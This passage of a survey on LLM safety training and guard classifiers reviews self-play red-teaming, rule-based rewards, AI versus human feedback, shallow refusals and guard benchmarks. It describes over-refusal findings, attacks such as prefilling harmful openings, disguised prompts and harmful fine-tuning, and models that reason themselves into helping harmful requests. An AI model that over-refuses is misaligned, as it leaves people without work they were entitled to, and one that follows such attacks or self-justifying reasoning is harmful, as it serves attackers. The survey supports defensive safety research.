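
They also found that GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These models differ in much more than safety training, so the smaller gains in the controlled test are a better guide to what safe-completions contribute.

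Because models had done both the training and the grading, Yuan and colleagues also used human reviewers. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled test, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. However, the prompts came from ordinary traffic, so these results are weak evidence of how either model would respond to a determined attacker who keeps trying new jailbreaks.

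### Self-play: training against a moving attacker

A developer can prepare for such attackers by training on known jailbreaks, but a fixed collection soon goes out of date. In self-play, the model produces new attacks as it trains. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender.

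Each round starts with a simple seed prompt, which is harmful half the time. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting a harmful seed to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. It then plays the defender and answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.

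The defender earns points for a harmless response. It earns more for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses points for doing the reverse. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so it can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. One drawback of this scoring is that the defender loses points if it gives a safe, partial answer to a harmful prompt and WildGuard does not count it as a refusal, even though safe-completion training would encourage that answer.

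Liu and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the game, no prompt draws a harmful response at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that harmful responses score below zero and a flat refusal scores exactly zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful response, the attacker would always use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But the proof defines harm by the judge's score, so it does not cover harm that the judge misses. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

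The table shows their results on disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that also supplied the training seeds.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless prompts answered before | Harmless prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
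| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 80.6% |

Liu and colleagues report reductions in attack success of up to 95%. Llama's attack success rate fell by about that much on undisguised harmful prompts, but it was already low, dropping from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised prompts, the rate fell by 38% to 68% for the four ordinary models, and attacks still succeeded often.

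Liu and colleagues found that self-play, in which the attacker keeps changing, protected the 14B Qwen model better than training against a fixed set of attacks. Attack success on the disguised prompts fell to 37.2% under self-play, but only to 50.5% with the fixed set. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% under self-play.

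WildGuard graded some of the tests as well as the training, so the defender might have learned to score well with WildGuard specifically, but the gains held up under other graders. With a different model as grader, an automated attack that repeatedly refines its prompt succeeded against the 14B model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were harder to stop, and their success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

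Self-play alone also made the 14B model much worse at following ordinary instructions. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Mixing ordinary examples into the training raised it to 38.1, and the results in the table include this step. This worked less well for Llama, whose score still dropped from 24.7 to 21.4.

Later work has changed almost every part of this design. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against using one model for both roles, partly because a model that is learning to refuse may also refuse to write attacks. It trains two separate models and can reward them by comparing answers instead of giving each an absolute score. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps the single model, but its judge applies written usage rules and scores each response from 1 to 5. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third role, aiming to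 use less human-annotated data. *DACE* (2026) tries to make attacks less repetitive by sorting attack strategies into a grid and rewarding the system for spreading its attacks evenly across it.

### What people still supply

These methods remove most of the work of labelling individual harmful answers, but people still decide what counts as harm. With less labelling, each remaining decision matters more. Anthropic's researchers chose their 16 principles in what they called an ad hoc way, and those principles shaped all 182,831 harmlessness labels. Earlier human input is also easy to overlook. Four of the five models that Liu and colleagues used had already been through standard RLHF, and the judge they used had been trained on labelled examples.

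| Method | Rules | Prompts | Judge | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles written by researchers | 42,496 harmful and 135,296 helpfulness prompts written by people, plus generated ones | A language model shown pre-written examples of the task | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI's written safety policies | Prompts sorted by safety category | A model with access to the policies | Checks after training |
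| Safe-completions | OpenAI's revised policies | Prompts sorted by safety category | Separate reward models for safety and helpfulness | Reviewers who compared the finished models |
| Self-RedTeam | Instructions for each role and WildGuard's definition of harm | 26,000 seeds from an existing dataset | WildGuard, trained beforehand on labelled examples | RLHF already applied to most of the starting models |
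| *Thomson* | An existing constitution, from which software writes detailed policies | Questions generated by a testing tool | Scoring rubrics based on the policies | Review of a subset of the policies |

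## Human and automated feedback compared

Constitutional AI did not establish whether a model's labels are as good as a person's, because the human raters in its comparison had followed different instructions. Later studies compared human and model labels directly.

### The same answers, labelled twice

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels on the same pairs of answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People had already marked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers had a language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the same pairs. For harmlessness, they used the comparisons from Bai and colleagues. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model.

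As in Constitutional AI, each label recorded how strongly the labeller preferred one answer. Models often favour an answer because of its position. In a check on pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position 18% of the time when the order was reversed, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

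People judged the finished models. For harmlessness, they marked each response as harmful or harmless. For the other two tasks, they ranked responses from different models.

| Result | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Harmless responses, adjusted for length | 64% | 78% | 91% |
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
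| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |

The 12-point gap in harmlessness was statistically significant, while the differences in summarising and helpfulness were not.

The harmlessness result is surprising because PaLM 2 Large agreed with the original human labels on only about 70% of the harmlessness pairs. The reward model trained on its labels was also slightly worse at predicting human choices than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). One possible but untested explanation is noise in the human labels, since Anthropic's researchers had often disagreed with the crowdworkers. A labeller that applies one idea of harm consistently could give a clearer reward even if it often disagrees with individual raters. Alternatively, the model trained on AI labels may have refused more often, which would have raised its score because a flat refusal counts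 as harmless and the test did not measure over-refusal.

The labeller was also much larger than the model in training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model matched or beat reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Some of the benefit of AI labels may therefore come from transferring a stronger model's abilities to a weaker one. Lee and colleagues partly checked for this by using Extra-Small as the labeller for summaries. People still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the labeller scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. This improved helpfulness even when the labeller and the starting model were identical. Lee and colleagues did not run either check on harmlessness.

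### Rewards built from written rules

For the harmlessness labels, the prompt gave PaLM 2 Large two worked examples but no definition of harm. OpenAI's rule-based rewards are much more specific. Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues observed that models judge narrow statements more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. But accuracy varied with grader size. On answers the researchers had labelled, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

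The policy specifies which propositions are desirable for each kind of prompt. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief refusal, and a message about self-harm calls for an empathetic one. Refusal is undesirable when a request looks dangerous but is harmless.

The probabilities then enter a weighted sum, which is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

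Each φ is the probability of one proposition (or of a combination of them, such as "ideal answer"), and each w is its weight. In the invented example below, the model should refuse the prompt, and the weights are 1.5 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −2 for disallowed content.

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
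| Short refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Compliance | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of varying quality to each safety prompt, and used the policy to rank them. They then chose weights that minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = max(0, 1 − (total reward of the better answer − total reward of the worse answer))

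The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the short refusal leads the scolding one by only 0.7, so the loss for that pair is 0.3. Changing the weight on judgmental language from −1 to −1.33 would remove that loss. A laptop can fit the weights in a couple of minutes because there are so few of them. The grader then scores new answers directly during reinforcement learning, so no reward model has to learn the rules from examples.

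For comparison, annotators who knew the policies well rated four answers to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings were used to train a reward model in the usual way. Members of the research team then judged the finished models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
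| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human labels produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of harmless prompts. Rule-based rewards had the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. F1 is a questionable way to choose a safeguard because it gives equal weight to dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals. It ranks the model without safety training above the one trained on human safety labels. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the model without safety training avoided disallowed content only 69.3% of the time. Rule-based rewards raised this to 96.0% and human labels to 99.8%. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer might well accept more over-refusal to gain those last few percentage points.

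The over-refusal came at least partly from how the human data were put together. The first model trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the test set. OpenAI had asked annotators for varied answers but had not specified how often to include a bad refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a bad refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Mu and colleagues added refusals to the harmless prompts and retrained the model, and the table shows this corrected version. A better-balanced dataset might have narrowed the gap further. Developers can also use both human and automated feedback. In smaller models, adding rule-based rewards to the human-trained reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

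In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu, 2026), a model classifies attributes of prompts and answers, and fixed rules turn these into a preference label. The system stores every step, so an auditor can recompute a label without running the model again. A matching result shows that the system applied the rules correctly, but the model may still have misclassified the attributes.

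### Attacking a model's current weaknesses

Rule-based rewards still need a fixed set of safety prompts. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, present Self-MOA, which generates new prompts aimed at whatever the model currently gets wrong. They tested it on four small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, after first removing each model's existing safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers.

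Self-MOA then ran for 15 rounds. In each round, one helper model wrote variations on harmful prompts and another disguised their intent. The target model answered each prompt several times, and two automated judges scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew harmful answers became training data for the helper models, and pairs of contrasting answers for the target.

Saha and colleagues trained the target on these pairs using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This version can balance several goals, and they gave safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness 0.01. They trained in five to eight stages of about 1,000 pairs each. For comparison, they used the same algorithm to train the same models on PKU-RLHF, a fixed dataset of about 70,000 human-labelled examples.

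Self-MOA was reportedly 17.1% safer than training on the human-labelled data across a group of attack datasets, and 12.3% safer on the SaladBench benchmark. These percentages compare the average harmfulness scores that an evaluator model gave the responses. They do not show how much the attack success rate fell or how many harmful answers the training prevented. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. A fall from 2.0 to 1.66 is 17%, but if every score were one point higher, the same improvement would be 11%.

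Human ratings give a less favourable picture. Raters scored answers to 30 prompts per model for safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Human-labelled data | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Self-MOA | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 |

Self-MOA's average is 7.9% higher, but the human-labelled data did better on two of the four models. Most of the difference comes from Gemma 2, where training on the human-labelled data had almost no effect. Without Gemma 2, the averages are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for the human-labelled data. With 30 prompts per model and one rater per prompt, even the larger differences are uncertain. Still, the ratings suggest that a small model can reach similar safety without new human labels and, according to Saha and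 colleagues, with 6 to 11 times less training data.

### How well matched the comparisons were

The three studies differ in how well they isolate the source of the feedback.

| | Lee and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Same | Same | New attacks against a fixed dataset |
| Amount of data | Same | 518 hand-labelled answers plus generated ones, against ratings for the full set of safety prompts | 6 to 11 times less for Self-MOA |
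| Other differences | AI labeller much larger than the trained model | Rules applied directly, without a reward model | Attacks adapted to each model |
| Final judges | People | People and automated graders | An evaluator model, with a small human check |

Lee and colleagues come closest to changing only the labels, and they found AI labels better for harmlessness. Mu and colleagues found that human labels produced a safer model, but their raters worked from detailed policies, whereas Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what was harmful. The instructions and the mix of examples may matter as much as whether a person or a model does the labelling. When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 answers to match the number their method used, the resulting model did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal than the models trained with rules or with the full human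 data. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

The choice of judge can also bias a comparison. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use the same kind of model judge to label training data and to evaluate the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models that learned from it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

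One study measured how much a judge favors its own student, meaning a model trained on the judge's outputs, by comparing the judge's win rate for that student with the average from two judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The final score is the mean of this percentage for the two judges, each rating its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the bias, though common, depends on which judges are paired.

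These were tests of general chat, and the students imitated a judge's answers instead of learning from its labels, so the effect may differ in size for refusals. The results still make human evaluation more valuable. Mu and colleagues used the same propositions in training and in some of their automated tests, but rule-based rewards also had the highest F1 score when people judged the responses. Those judges were researchers who knew the policy well, though, and users might judge the responses differently. Self-MOA used different models for training and evaluation, which avoids the most obvious form of the problem. Lee and colleagues relied on people for their main results, although a language model helped choose which version of each trained model those people would evaluate.

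### Costs and the case for keeping people

Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a human annotator, at 2023 prices. At those rates, 42,000 comparisons would cost about $2,500 with a model and $28,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the automated system.

Automated feedback may save more by making mistakes easier to correct than by replacing human labels. When Mu and colleagues improved a grader's instructions, the change applied to all their data at once. Human labels take longer to redo, and developers may discover a problem with them only after training, as happened with the model that refused everything. Automated grading still takes human work, since researchers had to label the 518 answers and repeatedly revise the grader's instructions until it judged those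 answers accurately.

The argument for keeping human feedback is strongest where a shared mistake would be serious. Lee and colleagues warn that a labeller's biases can pass into the trained model and grow there. They consider trained human experts who follow strict policies the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Mu and colleagues suggest combining their method with human data to reduce the risk of bias.

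Adding more labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both human and AI labels, it did no better than one trained on human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the AI judge as a biased measure of human preferences and uses human labels to reduce the effect of that bias. This correction worked better than simply mixing the two kinds of label. Models could therefore reasonably do most of the labelling, while people write the rules, label a sample large enough to reveal bias and judge the finished model.

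### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Better labels do not fix every weakness of refusal training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its token probabilities differed most from those of its base model at the beginning and much less later.

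The base model could also look safe if its answer began with a refusal. It normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test prompts, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pre-training had already taught it how a sentence like that usually continues.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.63. If training lowers the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if a response does begin with that opening, the chance that the rest of the harmful answer follows is still 0.9.

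Training on example answers and reinforcement learning both encourage this shortcut. People almost never write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it writes itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it would need to recover from. This applies whether the rewards come from people or from models.

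Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after 40. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a refusal could follow up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss of general helpfulness. The training also reduced the success rate of automatically optimised jailbreak prompts, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test set.

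Later work has found other ways to make refusals deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations carry a clear signal of harm well into a harmful answer. The signal is clearest when the system inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and the system can use this signal to trigger a refusal partway through.

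### Refusals lost in later training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, and harmful training data can quickly undo its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the model's weights. Harmless data can also weaken refusals. Training the model to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4%, and training it to write database queries raised it to 15.4%. The same harmless datasets barely affected Google's Gemma 7B.

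The largest changes during the harmful fine-tuning were again in the first few tokens, so Qi and colleagues tried restricting those changes. With this restriction, Llama 2's attack success rate after training on conversation summaries was only 3.2%, and its summaries were almost as good. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the restriction on customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights could leave it out.

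The wording of refusals may also affect how well they persist through further training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that models learn a standard refusal much as they learn any fixed sentence, even an unrelated one. The paper compares such refusals with responses that explain what is wrong with the particular request. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response before and after further training on harmless data.

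| Model and safety data | Standard refusals, before | Standard refusals, after | Specific responses, before | Specific responses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Do Not Answer | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SorryBench | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |

With specific responses, both models were safer after the extra training, but mainly because they were safer before it. Qwen's harmful rate rose slightly more with specific responses (30 points against 26). In every case, the models ended up giving harmful answers to most harmful prompts.

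Forgetting is only part of the explanation. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that had received further training in mathematical or coding reasoning. On 313 harmful prompts that contained no jailbreak, their attack success rates rose from below 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it, although the test used a fairly low threshold for harm. In many cases, the model's own reasoning produced a justification for helping, for example by assuming that someone who asked how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences.

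When asked whether the same prompts were safe, the models still correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. Yong and Bach found that adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%, so a developer who tests for the problem can fix it with little extra data. The results also show that a model can still label harmful requests correctly after training that stops it from refusing them. A companion classifier does only this labelling, and its developer can leave its weights unchanged when the main model goes through further training.

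## Training a companion classifier on labelled responses

Developers usually build a companion classifier, or guard model, by fine-tuning an ordinary language model. They write a list of harm categories, collect prompts and responses, and have people or a stronger model label each one. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to output a verdict on each exchange and, if the verdict is "unsafe", a harm category.

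### Llama Guard: a verdict and a category

Meta pioneered this approach in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in its family, to keep running costs low. The guard's input has four parts:

- numbered categories of harm, each with a description of what is and is not allowed;
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
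- the conversation;
- the format for the answer.

The guard's first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. A developer can use the probability of the first token as a score and set a threshold on it. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the response is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

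For training data, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had a Llama model write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team labelled each prompt and each response separately.

| Label | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
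| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Controlled substances | 566 | 581 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Total | 13,997 | 13,997 |

The data contains 678 more unsafe responses than unsafe prompts, so at least that many safe prompts received an unsafe response. The categories are very uneven in size. Meta set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which left only about 70 unsafe responses on self-harm for training.

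A model trained on one set of categories could memorise them. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted categories from the list in some training examples. If they deleted every category that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe", so the model had to check the text against the list it was given. A developer can therefore supply a different list without retraining the model, and can add two to four examples per category.

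### Why a response needs its own label

A guard that judges only the prompt cannot determine whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer, because the same harmful prompt can lead to either. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildGuard* that a guard that labels only harm cannot count over-refusals, because a mistaken refusal is harmless. WildGuard, the Allen Institute for AI model that served as the judge in Self-RedTeam, therefore labels refusals separately from harm.

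To teach the classifier the difference, Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to several models, with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. Since the paired responses share a prompt, any difference in their labels must come from the responses. GPT-4 labelled the responses, and the researchers re-sorted those that had not followed the instruction. On 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of human annotators on 95% of refusal labels and 92% of labels for harmful prompts, but on only 82% of labels for harmful responses. The full training set has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 include a response.

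WildGuard came close to GPT-4 at detecting refusals and did much better than earlier open models. Rao and colleagues also used it as a filter around Tulu 2, an open chat model, replacing the answer with a refusal whenever WildGuard flagged the prompt or the response. The success rate of disguised harmful prompts fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1% of the attacks still succeeded. The test favoured WildGuard because the same attack-writing method had produced the test prompts and many of WildGuard's training prompts. The test also does not show how many attacks the response check alone would have stopped.

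### Fixed categories or a policy supplied at run time

A conventional classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples, so, as with RLHF, changing the policy means relabelling and retraining. Llama Guard's replaceable list of categories partly solved this problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) objects that Meta trained and tested Llama Guard models within one set of categories, which does not show how well they adapt to others. Inan and colleagues did test the first version on two public datasets with different categories, but they had trained it on only one policy.

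Newer guards are designed to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each reads a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating without first collecting labelled examples. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

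This flexibility takes a lot of computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power, even though fast classifiers screen some of the traffic first. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so labelled data remain worthwhile for a complex risk that changes slowly.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy in the input, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would also score about 46% if its errors were independent.

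Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters, gives its verdict without reasoning first. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The guard computes a number z for each of the two possible answers and converts them into a score:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If z is 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is 0.82, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. Calvi and colleagues trained the guard on about 54.1 million examples, many of which pair one text with several questions. For example, a text about kidnapping should get a "yes" to a question about kidnapping and a "no" to one about physical violence. The guard therefore has to learn to judge a text against the specific question rather than only recognise that the text is generally unsafe.

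Each verdict takes only one token, but applying a long policy takes many questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied a policy with ten harm labels to posts from the social network Bluesky, and Shieldstral had to run ten times per post, with the full policy in the input each time.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, a model with 4 billion parameters, lets developers choose between a direct verdict and one with reasoning. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 33 milliseconds for a direct verdict on a text under a custom policy. Reasoning took longer and did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised the model's F1 score (out of 100) from 72 to 83 for a game-related policy but lowered it from 86 to 73 for a film-related one.

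Written reasoning can help a reviewer see how a guard reached its verdict. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy, so auditors can't fully rely on it. *AdaGuard* (2026) tries to reduce computation by giving a verdict on every policy but writing out reasoning only for those it predicts will be difficult.

Calvi and colleagues compared guards on 52 harm categories that differed from those in Shieldstral's training data. Shieldstral's F1 score was 91.3%, slightly below gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's 94.1%, though Shieldstral is about a seventh of the size and outputs only one token. The test probably favoured Shieldstral somewhat, because the test texts were contrasting pairs written by language models, much like part of Shieldstral's training data.

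### How guards score on responses

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The example below uses results from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), which presents a small guard that scores responses while a model is writing them. In this comparison, WildGuardTest, a test set built by Rao and colleagues, has 1,689 responses, about 282 of them harmful. The guard caught about 197 of the harmful responses, missed about 85, and wrongly flagged about 69 harmless ones.

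precision = 197 / (197 + 69) = 74.1%

recall = 197 / (197 + 85) = 69.9%

F1 = 2 × 197 / (2 × 197 + 69 + 85) = 71.9%

Accuracy is a poor guide here. The guard classified 90.9% of all responses correctly, but a guard that called every response safe would score 83.3% without catching any harmful ones. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores harmless responses that were correctly passed, but like precision, it depends on how common harmful responses are in the test set. If half the responses were harmful and the guard's error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise to 93% and its F1 to about 80%. An F1 of 72% on one benchmark may therefore reflect the same ability as 80% on another.

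Lenin and colleagues compiled a table of F1 scores, given as percentages, for many open guard models on six benchmarks. The models include Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain questions and answers with human safety labels. HarmBench has answers to harmful requests, while XSTest has responses to prompts that sound risky, most of them safe. Aegis 2.0 uses Nvidia's harm categories.

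| Guard | Parameters | Average | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 65.6 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 68.9 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4B | 80.2 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 77.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 80.9 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
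| WildGuard | 7B | 81.4 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| Shieldstral | 3B | 82.5 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 83.6 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | 83.6 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 |

Size matters surprisingly little, since the largest guard in the table has the lowest average and the smallest is level with the best. WildGuard, from 2024, is still within about two points of the top. HaloGuard 2.0's average probably overstates its performance somewhat, because Lenin and colleagues used its mistakes on these six benchmarks to design its second round of training. They excluded the benchmark texts, but the guard still got extra training on the kinds of cases the benchmarks contain. They also chose its thresholds using the benchmarks, though a check on held-out halves suggests that this added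 only 0.3 points.

### Text unlike the training data

High benchmark scores may not carry over to new kinds of text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

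Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, whereas the public set included about 500 harmless ones, on which a guard can score well by rarely flagging anything. This difference cannot explain the whole drop, because the counts imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have seen public test prompts during training, but the new prompts may also have been harder. The experiment covered only prompts, so it is indirect evidence about how guards would judge responses.

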